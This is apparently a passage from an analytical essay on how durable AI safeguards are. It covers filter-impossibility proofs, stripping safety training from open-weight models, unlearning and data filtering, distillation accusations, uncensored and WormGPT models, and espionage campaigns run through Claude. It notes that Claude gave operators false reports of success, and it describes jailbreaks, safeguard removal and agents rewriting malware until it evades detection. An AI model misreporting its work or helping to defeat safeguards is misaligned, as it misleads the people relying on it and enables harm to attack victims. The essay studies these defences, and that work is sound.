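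These safeguards also hinder honest users. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they get in the way of some harmless work. A user whose request triggers them can retry it on a less capable model.

### A theoretical limit on filters

The mixture calculation by Wolf and colleagues suggested that a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that a model retains. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient filter can catch such prompts before they reach the model.

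Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but nobody can solve it without a certain amount of computing, however clever they are. Let that amount be t, and suppose that the filter can spend f on each prompt and the model can spend m, with

f < t ≤ m

If the puzzle contains a harmful instruction, the model can recover it but the filter can't. The filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let the prompt through or block harmless prompts as well.

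The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles have to exist, which many cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter has to run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. The filter can't use the model's internal workings, though its maker can test prompts on the model beforehand. Harmless prompts also have to vary enough for disguised harmful ones to blend in.

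The theorem proves only that such a model exists, not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. Ball and colleagues built a model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

A separate theorem covers filters on answers. For any model, there is another of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But the filter has no access to the standard of harm, so the result fits subtle damage better than obvious damage. One of Ball and colleagues' examples is a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain kinds of client, which is much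 harder to recognise than the recipe for a known poison.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgement. This is most worrying for someone who has to rely on another company's model without being able to inspect it. A developer that keeps its own model is in a better position because it can look inside, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does. The probe takes its reading after the chat model has done the heavy computation, so Ball and colleagues' assumption that the filter is too slow only partly applies to it. The probe could still miss things, but their proof doesn't show that it must.

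### Where the protection ends

Everything described so far applies to people who use one company's service. It has no effect on a model that a government trains for itself, or on an open-weight model that a fraud ring runs on rented machines.

The value of these safeguards therefore depends on what their users could get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies this principle in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools and models provide. For example, getting a chatbot to help knock a website offline scores zero if black-market services already do it equally well. A jailbreak's score can fall over the years as other models catch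 up.

By that reasoning, a hosted model's safeguards do the most good while the model is ahead of the alternatives, and less as the gap closes. The UK AI Security Institute calls the delay they create an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new ability to fix software or prepare for attacks before malicious people can get it cheaply. For a scam that an older open model can already write, hardly any buffer remains, and Narayanan and colleagues' conclusion still holds. For help that only a few safeguarded models can give, refusals and classifiers can stop people with money as well as teenagers, until someone else builds an equally capable model without safeguards.

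## Can safety training survive when others hold the weights?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier and has no account to lose, so the model's own training is the only remaining safeguard. Ordinary safety training can be removed cheaply, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the safeguards of open-weight models as much easier to remove than those of closed models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk remaining after release depends largely on whether safety training survives further training. The framework was developed jointly by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models.

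### Why safety training comes off

Safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge. Training a model to decline questions about dangerous viruses usually doesn't remove its knowledge of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. Further training can then quickly bring back a hidden ability. This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that further training wears away the effects of alignment before those of pretraining.

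The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. The developer has to settle on one set of weights and publish it. The attacker can then study those weights, try an attack, and start again from a saved copy if it fails, losing only computing time.

People can even weaken safety training by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safeguards. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own records might weaken the model's refusals without noticing, so more durable safeguards would help honest users too.

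Size partly protects the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one such group publishes an altered model, people with no technical skill can download it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

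The altered copies also become more worrying as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases a model's dangerous abilities more when the model is larger.

### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer can try to prepare a model for the attack. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model for harm, checks how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that it would have worked less well. In outline, the developer looks for weights that minimise

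error on ordinary tasks + λ × harmful ability after the simulated attack

where λ is how much weight the developer gives to resisting attack compared with being useful. The hope is to find weights from which every route back to harmful behaviour is long, so that removing the safeguards takes something closer to training a new model.

Casper and colleagues note that each existing method trains against a narrow class of simulated attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different kind. They suggest that developers could train against a wider variety or apply such methods during pretraining, but also that there may be fundamental limits to what training after pretraining can hide.

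Researchers often measure durability in training steps. Each step is one update to the weights, based on a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defence lasts only several hundred steps when other people attack it. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples at 16 per step is only 625 steps. But outside testers have also broken many defences within dozens of steps, including some designed to resist retraining.

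Inventors test their defences against the attacks they had in mind, but small changes in an attacker's settings can determine whether a defence holds. The defences that last tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. This is a serious flaw in a product, and it also makes it easy to mistake general damage for a durable defence, because a model that has become worse at everything will also be worse at harmful tasks.

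*TamperBench* (2026) describes the field as having a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which papers differ in their attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. It introduces a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences. A shared test should make it harder for a defence to look good merely because its inventor chose a weak attack.

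Most developers of open-weight models don't publish even a basic test of what happens when the model is fine-tuned for harm. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had run such a test before release and reported the results.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that has already acquired it. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, works on the numbers that make up the model's internal state. Let h be the state that a piece of text produced before unlearning and h′ the state it produces afterwards. The training aims for

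h′ ≈ h on harmless text, and h′ · h ≈ 0 on dangerous text

The second condition puts the new state at right angles to the old one. The aim is to disrupt how the model processes dangerous subjects and leave everything else unchanged.

A model that had really lost some knowledge should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it. Most models that have been through unlearning need far less. Tse and colleagues cite research in which as few as ten training examples, on unrelated subjects, undid the best unlearning methods available. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned a model on harmless text that wasn't about biology. That text could hardly have supplied the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

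O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach a model false information about biological threats, hoping it would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had a chat model rewrite scientific papers to include errors, and added the results to the training text. This didn't help, and models trained on the altered papers often scored higher on questions about the real subject, possibly because text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

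### Never teaching it

The remaining approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text instead of removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on an unfiltered collection of about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text) and the others on filtered versions of it.

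The filter started with a list of terms taken from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. It flagged any document containing two or more of the terms. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8% of all documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which evaluated their content and kept many harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

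O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using harmless questions about neighbouring subjects. On the standard test, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

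On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests, and the two differed greatly only after the models were retrained.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The models resisted relearning the material throughout the test, which ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much retraining as the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls careful selection of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

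In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The retraining text was about 1/1,800 the size of the models' original training data, and the attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, that costs about $136. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

They think the real obstacle may be getting the text for retraining. Researchers spent over $200,000 making the documents and questions used in the experiment, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins. Teaching a model to help with an actual weapon would require more dangerous material and experts able to recognise it. This obstacle is plausible for an amateur or a small group, but a state weapons programme presumably has suitable documents already. Nobody has worked out how good the text must be for retraining to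 succeed, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much protection this obstacle offers.

A filtered model can also use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did badly without the passages but well with them. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

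O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information by searching, its user can too, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact in a single paper, but less convincing for a project that depends on understanding fifty papers and noticing which disagree. But human experts search their own field much better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of the field might also search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

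The result may not fully carry over to the best models. The models in the experiment were weak for their size, hadn't learned to follow instructions, and answered only short test questions. Larger models may need stricter filtering if they can learn a fact from fewer mentions or piece it together from harmless text.

The filtered model is nonetheless the clearest exception so far to the claim that every friendly model has an equally dangerous counterpart. Removing its refusals produces a model that will try to help with a virus but lacks the necessary knowledge. The friendly version lacks that knowledge too, which makes it less useful to vaccine researchers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its experiments suggest that a developer could train the missing material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while the same work would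 remain "quite expensive for an adversary". The developer could then publish the filtered version and keep the retrained one for vetted scientists.

### How dangerous did OpenAI's open model become?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had a team retrain it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

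The altered model refused almost nothing and still did about as well as before on a set of difficult science questions. This is better evidence for the premise of equal capability than Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot, because Wallace and colleagues started from a nearly finished model and could compare it before and after the change.

The version trained specifically for biology improved further. It outscored human experts on one written test about biological threats but remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. The two models were about equal on average in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. The version trained for computer security performed worse than o3.

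OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model at biology, though usually by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points above a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to everyone, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

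OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had a reason to prefer a reassuring answer. But its comparison probably overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because the team retrained gpt-oss for harm and didn't do the same to the rival open models.

A bigger limitation is that the conclusion was relative to the models people could already download and to OpenAI's rating of o3. By the time of the release, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the total risk can still rise a long way if every developer shows only that its model is a little more dangerous than the last one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a more capable open-weight model would do after the same treatment.

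OpenAI had also filtered the training text for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. This seems to have achieved little, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Halving the text about a virus still leaves material for the model to learn from, which helps explain the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker might not gain much by training the model on the removed text, but that is because the filtering had reduced its biology ability so little.

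### Facts, skills and intentions

Filtering works best on facts that appear in a small share of documents and that few honest users need. Even then, the developer has to remove a broad enough range of material. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields of science has produced durable safeguards, whereas filtering out very specialised topics has not. One possible reason is that related material left in the training text makes the missing knowledge easy to recover.

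Harmful programming knowledge can't be separated from useful knowledge in this way. To repair a flaw in a bank's software, an engineer has to find it and understand what an intruder could do with it, and the intruder needs the same understanding. Filtering strict enough to stop a model from attacking software would probably also leave it unable to write or defend software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering is hard to get right for such dual-use knowledge because the model's behaviour towards its user is what matters. Fraud is an even harder case, since a model that can write a genuine letter from a bank can also write a convincing fake.

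A model needs precise information to explain how to alter a virus, but hardly any to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering out toxic text has worked much less well than filtering out biology. When they tested models from Maini and colleagues' work on safety pretraining, the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain than the unfiltered ones. The work on emergent misalignment is consistent with their explanation, since a few thousand bad examples were enough to change GPT-4o's character across many subjects.

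Teaching good values during pretraining may make them somewhat more durable. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), researchers added safety-related text at different points and later fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems. Adding the text at the start or a fifth of the way through helped the values persist. But fine-tuning on mathematics problems is a much gentler test than a deliberate attempt to remove the values.

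### What raising the bar means

Casper and colleagues accept that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They say the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous", which developers often call raising the bar. With such safeguards, someone who holds the weights needs more money, data or skill to produce a harmful version, but can still produce one.

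The height of the bar depends on other people's models as well. An attacker will usually take the cheapest route, so if c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of getting the same harmful ability from each available model, the cost that matters is

c = min(c₁, c₂, …)

Suppose one developer filters its training text so well that restoring the dangerous knowledge costs $200,000, while another publishes an equally capable model that anyone can make dangerous for $100. The minimum cost of getting a dangerous model is then $100, whether or not the first developer filters. Developers therefore have a strong reason to filter together, but little reason to go first.

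Sharing an altered model, like sharing a jailbreak, reduces the effort each user needs, but the developer cannot block the model as it can block a jailbreak on its own service. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take copies down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier for casual users, but not for motivated ones, who can find or keep a copy elsewhere.

How much these protections help therefore depends on who is trying to get around them. Ordinary safety training deters people who won't modify the model. Filtering could also stop a skilled programmer who has a good computer but no access to specialist biology, as long as nobody else has published a suitable model. It would probably only delay a group with its own biologists and a few million dollars.

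## What does it cost to skip alignment, and who does it?

Someone who wants a model's help with something harmful can train one from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, copy a stronger model by training their own on its answers, or get past the safeguards of a hosted one. Most such people don't care which, as long as the model can do the work. So making Claude harder to misuse leaves a fraud ring worse off only if its other options cost more or can't do the job.

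### The cheapest route

As with the choice among open-weight models, an attacker choosing among all four routes will usually take the cheapest one that reaches the ability needed. For an ability x, the barrier is

B(x) = the lowest cost among the routes that reach x

Suppose that misusing a hosted model costs 1 unit while its safeguards are poor and 100 units after the developer improves them. Suppose also that an open-weight model, about as capable as the hosted model was four months ago, costs 10 units to adapt and run.

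| Ability | Cost of the hosted route | Cost of the open-weight route | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the developer improves its safeguards | 1 | 10, or not yet possible | 1 |
| More than four months old, afterwards | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Newer, afterwards | 100 | Not yet possible | 100 |

The developer has made its own model a hundred times as hard to misuse, but the barrier to the older abilities has risen only tenfold. Making the model a thousand times as hard to misuse would not raise that barrier further, but it would help with the newer abilities, each of which keeps the higher barrier until open-weight models catch up. If progress is steady, the higher barrier always covers the abilities added in roughly the last four months.

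The obstacles to skipping alignment include technical skill and the risk of leaving records, as well as money. A spy agency can easily afford to rent chips but may worry a great deal about leaving records on an American company's servers. A teenager doesn't have that worry but can't install a model. They may therefore find different routes to an unaligned model difficult.

### What training from scratch costs

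Leaving out alignment hardly makes a new model cheaper, because most of the money goes into making it capable. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the later training of InstructGPT, which taught it to follow instructions as well as to behave, took less than 2% as much computing as the original training of GPT-3. This later stage of training has grown since then, but much of the growth has gone into making models more capable, and someone who wants a useful malicious model needs that part too.

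Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how many calculations went into training some well-known models. A rough formula turns those estimates into money:

cost = C / (3,600 × s × u) × p

C is the number of calculations, s is the number a chip can do per second at its fastest, u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and p is the price of renting one chip for an hour. The costs below are for a chip assumed to do 10^15 calculations a second at its fastest, run at 40% of that speed and rent for $4 an hour. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, or roughly $16 million of computing. The cost is about $180 million for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about $1.4 billion for xAI's Grok 4, though Epoch AI labels its estimates for those two models speculative.

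The formula estimates that the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.3 million chip-hours, fairly close to the figure of about 2.8 million reported by its Chinese developer, DeepSeek. But the formula covers only the computing for the final model. Failed experiments, salaries and data cost extra, while large buyers probably pay less than $4 per chip-hour.

Almost no criminal group could afford these sums, but a government could. Even a government would only have reason to spend this much if it wanted something the cheaper routes don't offer, such as secrecy or a model that nobody can take away.

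### How long open-weight models take to catch up

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the leading models. They used an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, up slightly from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

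"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, and the gap grew to six months when Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. They also give two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose versions perform worse.

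The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in computer security, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model in the test was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI gives less weight to the longer attacks because it has fewer of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions in its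 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model's overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that open-weight models' short lag behind February's models didn't predict how soon they would match April's. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, gives a first indication. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model attempted to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

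In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so this shows a threat to small and badly protected companies rather than to a bank. Kimi K3 hadn't matched the April models after three months, which is consistent with a lag of four to seven months.

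For abilities that open-weight models already have, 10 may be too high for the open-weight route. AISI calculated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model also got less far than GLM-5.2, so its low price per run doesn't mean a break-in would be cheap. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent chips instead, and would probably pay more. Removing a model's refusals adds perhaps a few hundred dollars, or nothing if somebody has already published an altered copy. On the hosted route, the cost depends heavily on the service, as FAR.AI's jailbreak searches showed.

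### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI each forbids rivals from distilling its models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain how the operation could pass for ordinary use. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven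 laboratories based in China, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies claim this has narrowed the gap with American models and cut the companies' research and computing costs, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models* reports that they also alleged Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train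 Kimi K3. Fable came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, so if the allegation is true, the copying must have happened late in Kimi K3's training.

None of the six companies immediately answered a request for comment, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, the former head of a Chinese company's research institute told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to kick away the ladder behind it.

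The reply that the practice is common has some force. Engadget notes that Elon Musk has admitted under cross-examination that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models, and Computer Weekly points out that the American accusers face claims of using other people's data without permission. But this doesn't show that the accused didn't do it. It is also unclear how much the copying achieved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Counts of exchanges also don't show how good Kimi K3 would have been without them.

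Distillation on this scale is practical for AI companies but not for fraud rings. At an assumed five cents per exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.5 million, although people who use stolen payment cards would pay less. Whoever does the copying also needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. But once an AI company publishes the weights of the resulting model, a fraud ring can use it for almost nothing. Distillation therefore helps fraud rings by improving the open-weight models available to them.

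A hosted model's safeguards may limit what a rival can copy. For example, anyone who collects Fable's answers on computer security will often get answers from the older model that takes over when a safeguard blocks Fable. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 does well in general but is far behind at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation, though Moonshot may simply have put less effort into that skill.

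### Do the safeguards come with the copy?

Training a new model on another model's answers doesn't copy the original developer's classifiers, but it may copy refusals. If the answers include refusals, the new model will tend to refuse similar requests. A copier who asks only for computer programs and mathematics will collect hardly any refusals, and can delete those. The training may also weaken the new model's existing safeguards.

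Anthropic warned that illicitly distilled models may lack safeguards, and that governments could use them for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar point in April, but he was referring to guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) shows. A model could lose those guardrails and still refuse to help with a virus.

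To find out whether distilled copies inherit refusals, researchers would have to start from the same weights, distil one copy from a safeguarded model and another from its helpful-only version, and compare what the copies refuse. The behaviour of the accused companies' models is weaker evidence. Z.ai, one of the six, makes GLM-5.2, which refuses quite a lot. It may have learned to refuse from American models, or Z.ai may have trained it to, and researchers can't tell which from the finished model.

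### How developers' safeguards compare

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with computer attacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required working step by step towards exploiting a flaw, with no malicious purpose stated. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

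UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In AISI's earlier tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got around the refusals with very little effort.

The comparison between countries isn't entirely fair, because CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers running, and the Chinese ones from downloaded weights, which have no classifiers. CAISI notes that tests through Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The figures show what an attacker faces on each route, so they are useful for estimating the barrier, but they are a poor guide to how carefully each company trained its model. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it tested the open-weight models before anyone had retrained them.

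Z.ai and Moonshot therefore haven't skipped alignment altogether. They have trained models that follow instructions well, and at least GLM-5.2 refuses openly criminal requests. But they have mostly skipped the expensive part that covers dual-use work, and they have given up monitoring by publishing the weights. Someone who expects villains to build unaligned models would probably not think of these companies first.

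### Who removes what is left

Many people strip the refusals from open-weight models, and most are open about it. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj found more than 8,600 collections of model files that people had published after modifying a model's safeguards. The 20 altered models he tested complied with about 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with about 19% for unaltered models.

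The 8,600 probably include far fewer distinct models, since people repackage the same one for different kinds of computer. The count is also weak evidence of crime, because people can make or want a model that refuses nothing without bad intentions. Novelists, security researchers and people tired of being lectured by chatbots all have reasons to want one. But the count does confirm the mildest case of the argument about friendly and evil models, which is that unaligned versions of friendly open-weight models exist in large numbers.

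Criminals sell their own chatbots. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023, and its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025), by Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks, describes two later products sold under the same name. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had given ordinary models instructions to behave badly.

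So at least some of the products that look most like evil models are friendly models under a different name. A buyer pays for someone else's jailbreak and the branding. Criminals can therefore get these products without doing their own research, but xAI could have cut off one of the two by closing an account.

### Why spies use friendly models

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. The group used Claude, a hosted model with safety training, and lied about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Claude's output also included false reports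 of success, so the operators had to check it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, finds that every class of attacker the company investigated worked in the same way. One group, whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected again. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

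Criminals did much the same. Anthropic describes several people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One used a stolen access key to run Claude at somebody else's expense for about three weeks. Another took login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A state intelligence service could have adapted an open-weight model, or perhaps trained its own. It presumably chose Claude because Claude was better, needed no hardware and could be persuaded to help. The attackers didn't need an evil model, because the individual steps of a break-in look much like those of a legitimate security test, and a capable model that means well can carry out most of them without understanding what it is doing.

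This weakens the fourth premise of the argument, that somebody with the means wants the unaligned model. People who want help doing harm have little reason to build an unaligned model if a friendly one helps them enough. The fact that spies didn't use unaligned models doesn't show that those models are harmless. In the invented example, every attacker uses the hosted model while it costs 1, whether the open-weight route costs 10 or 10,000, so their choice shows only which route is cheapest.

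Better safeguards should therefore change what attackers do, and they may already have. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none on Fable or Mythos, the models it guards most closely. But Fable had only been on sale since June, so there was less time to misuse it. An attacker who gives up on Fable can also easily switch to Opus, from the same company, before considering GLM-5.2.

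Switching to another developer's model is also fairly easy. Anthropic notes that anyone can now download software that organises AI agents to carry out each stage of an attack, reproducing much of what the attackers built around Claude in the 2025 campaign. Since the attackers' methods no longer depend on one model, losing access to Claude may set them back only a few months in capability.

### The attacks nobody sees

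Nearly all of this evidence about spies comes from a company monitoring its own service, and nobody can monitor an attacker's private copy of an open-weight model in the same way.

Uneven detection can greatly distort the evidence. Suppose attackers carry out 100 operations with hosted models and 300 with open-weight ones, and investigators detect half of the hosted operations and 2% of the open-weight ones. They will know of 50 hosted cases and 6 open-weight ones, so hosted models will appear to account for about 89% of the misuse when their true share is 25%. These numbers are invented, but the published cases don't rule them out.

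Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common any kind of misuse is. The company has commercial reasons to show that it catches attackers and that its best-protected models aren't misused. But admitting that Russian spies used Claude against Ukraine is bad publicity, so the basic claim that capable attackers misuse hosted models is probably reliable. It is much harder to know how often they use something else.

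Investigators who start from the victim avoid part of the bias, because they look for traces of an intrusion regardless of where the model ran. Sometimes they find a stolen key or a program that sends requests to a particular service. But a fraudulent email from an altered copy of GLM-5.2 looks much like one from Claude, and the recipient usually can't tell that a model wrote it.

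## Does alignment research help people build malicious models?

A fraud ring that runs its own model still has to get it to do what the ring wants, and alignment researchers publish methods for doing that. The dual-use objection to their work is that a method for making a model follow its maker's intentions works for any maker.

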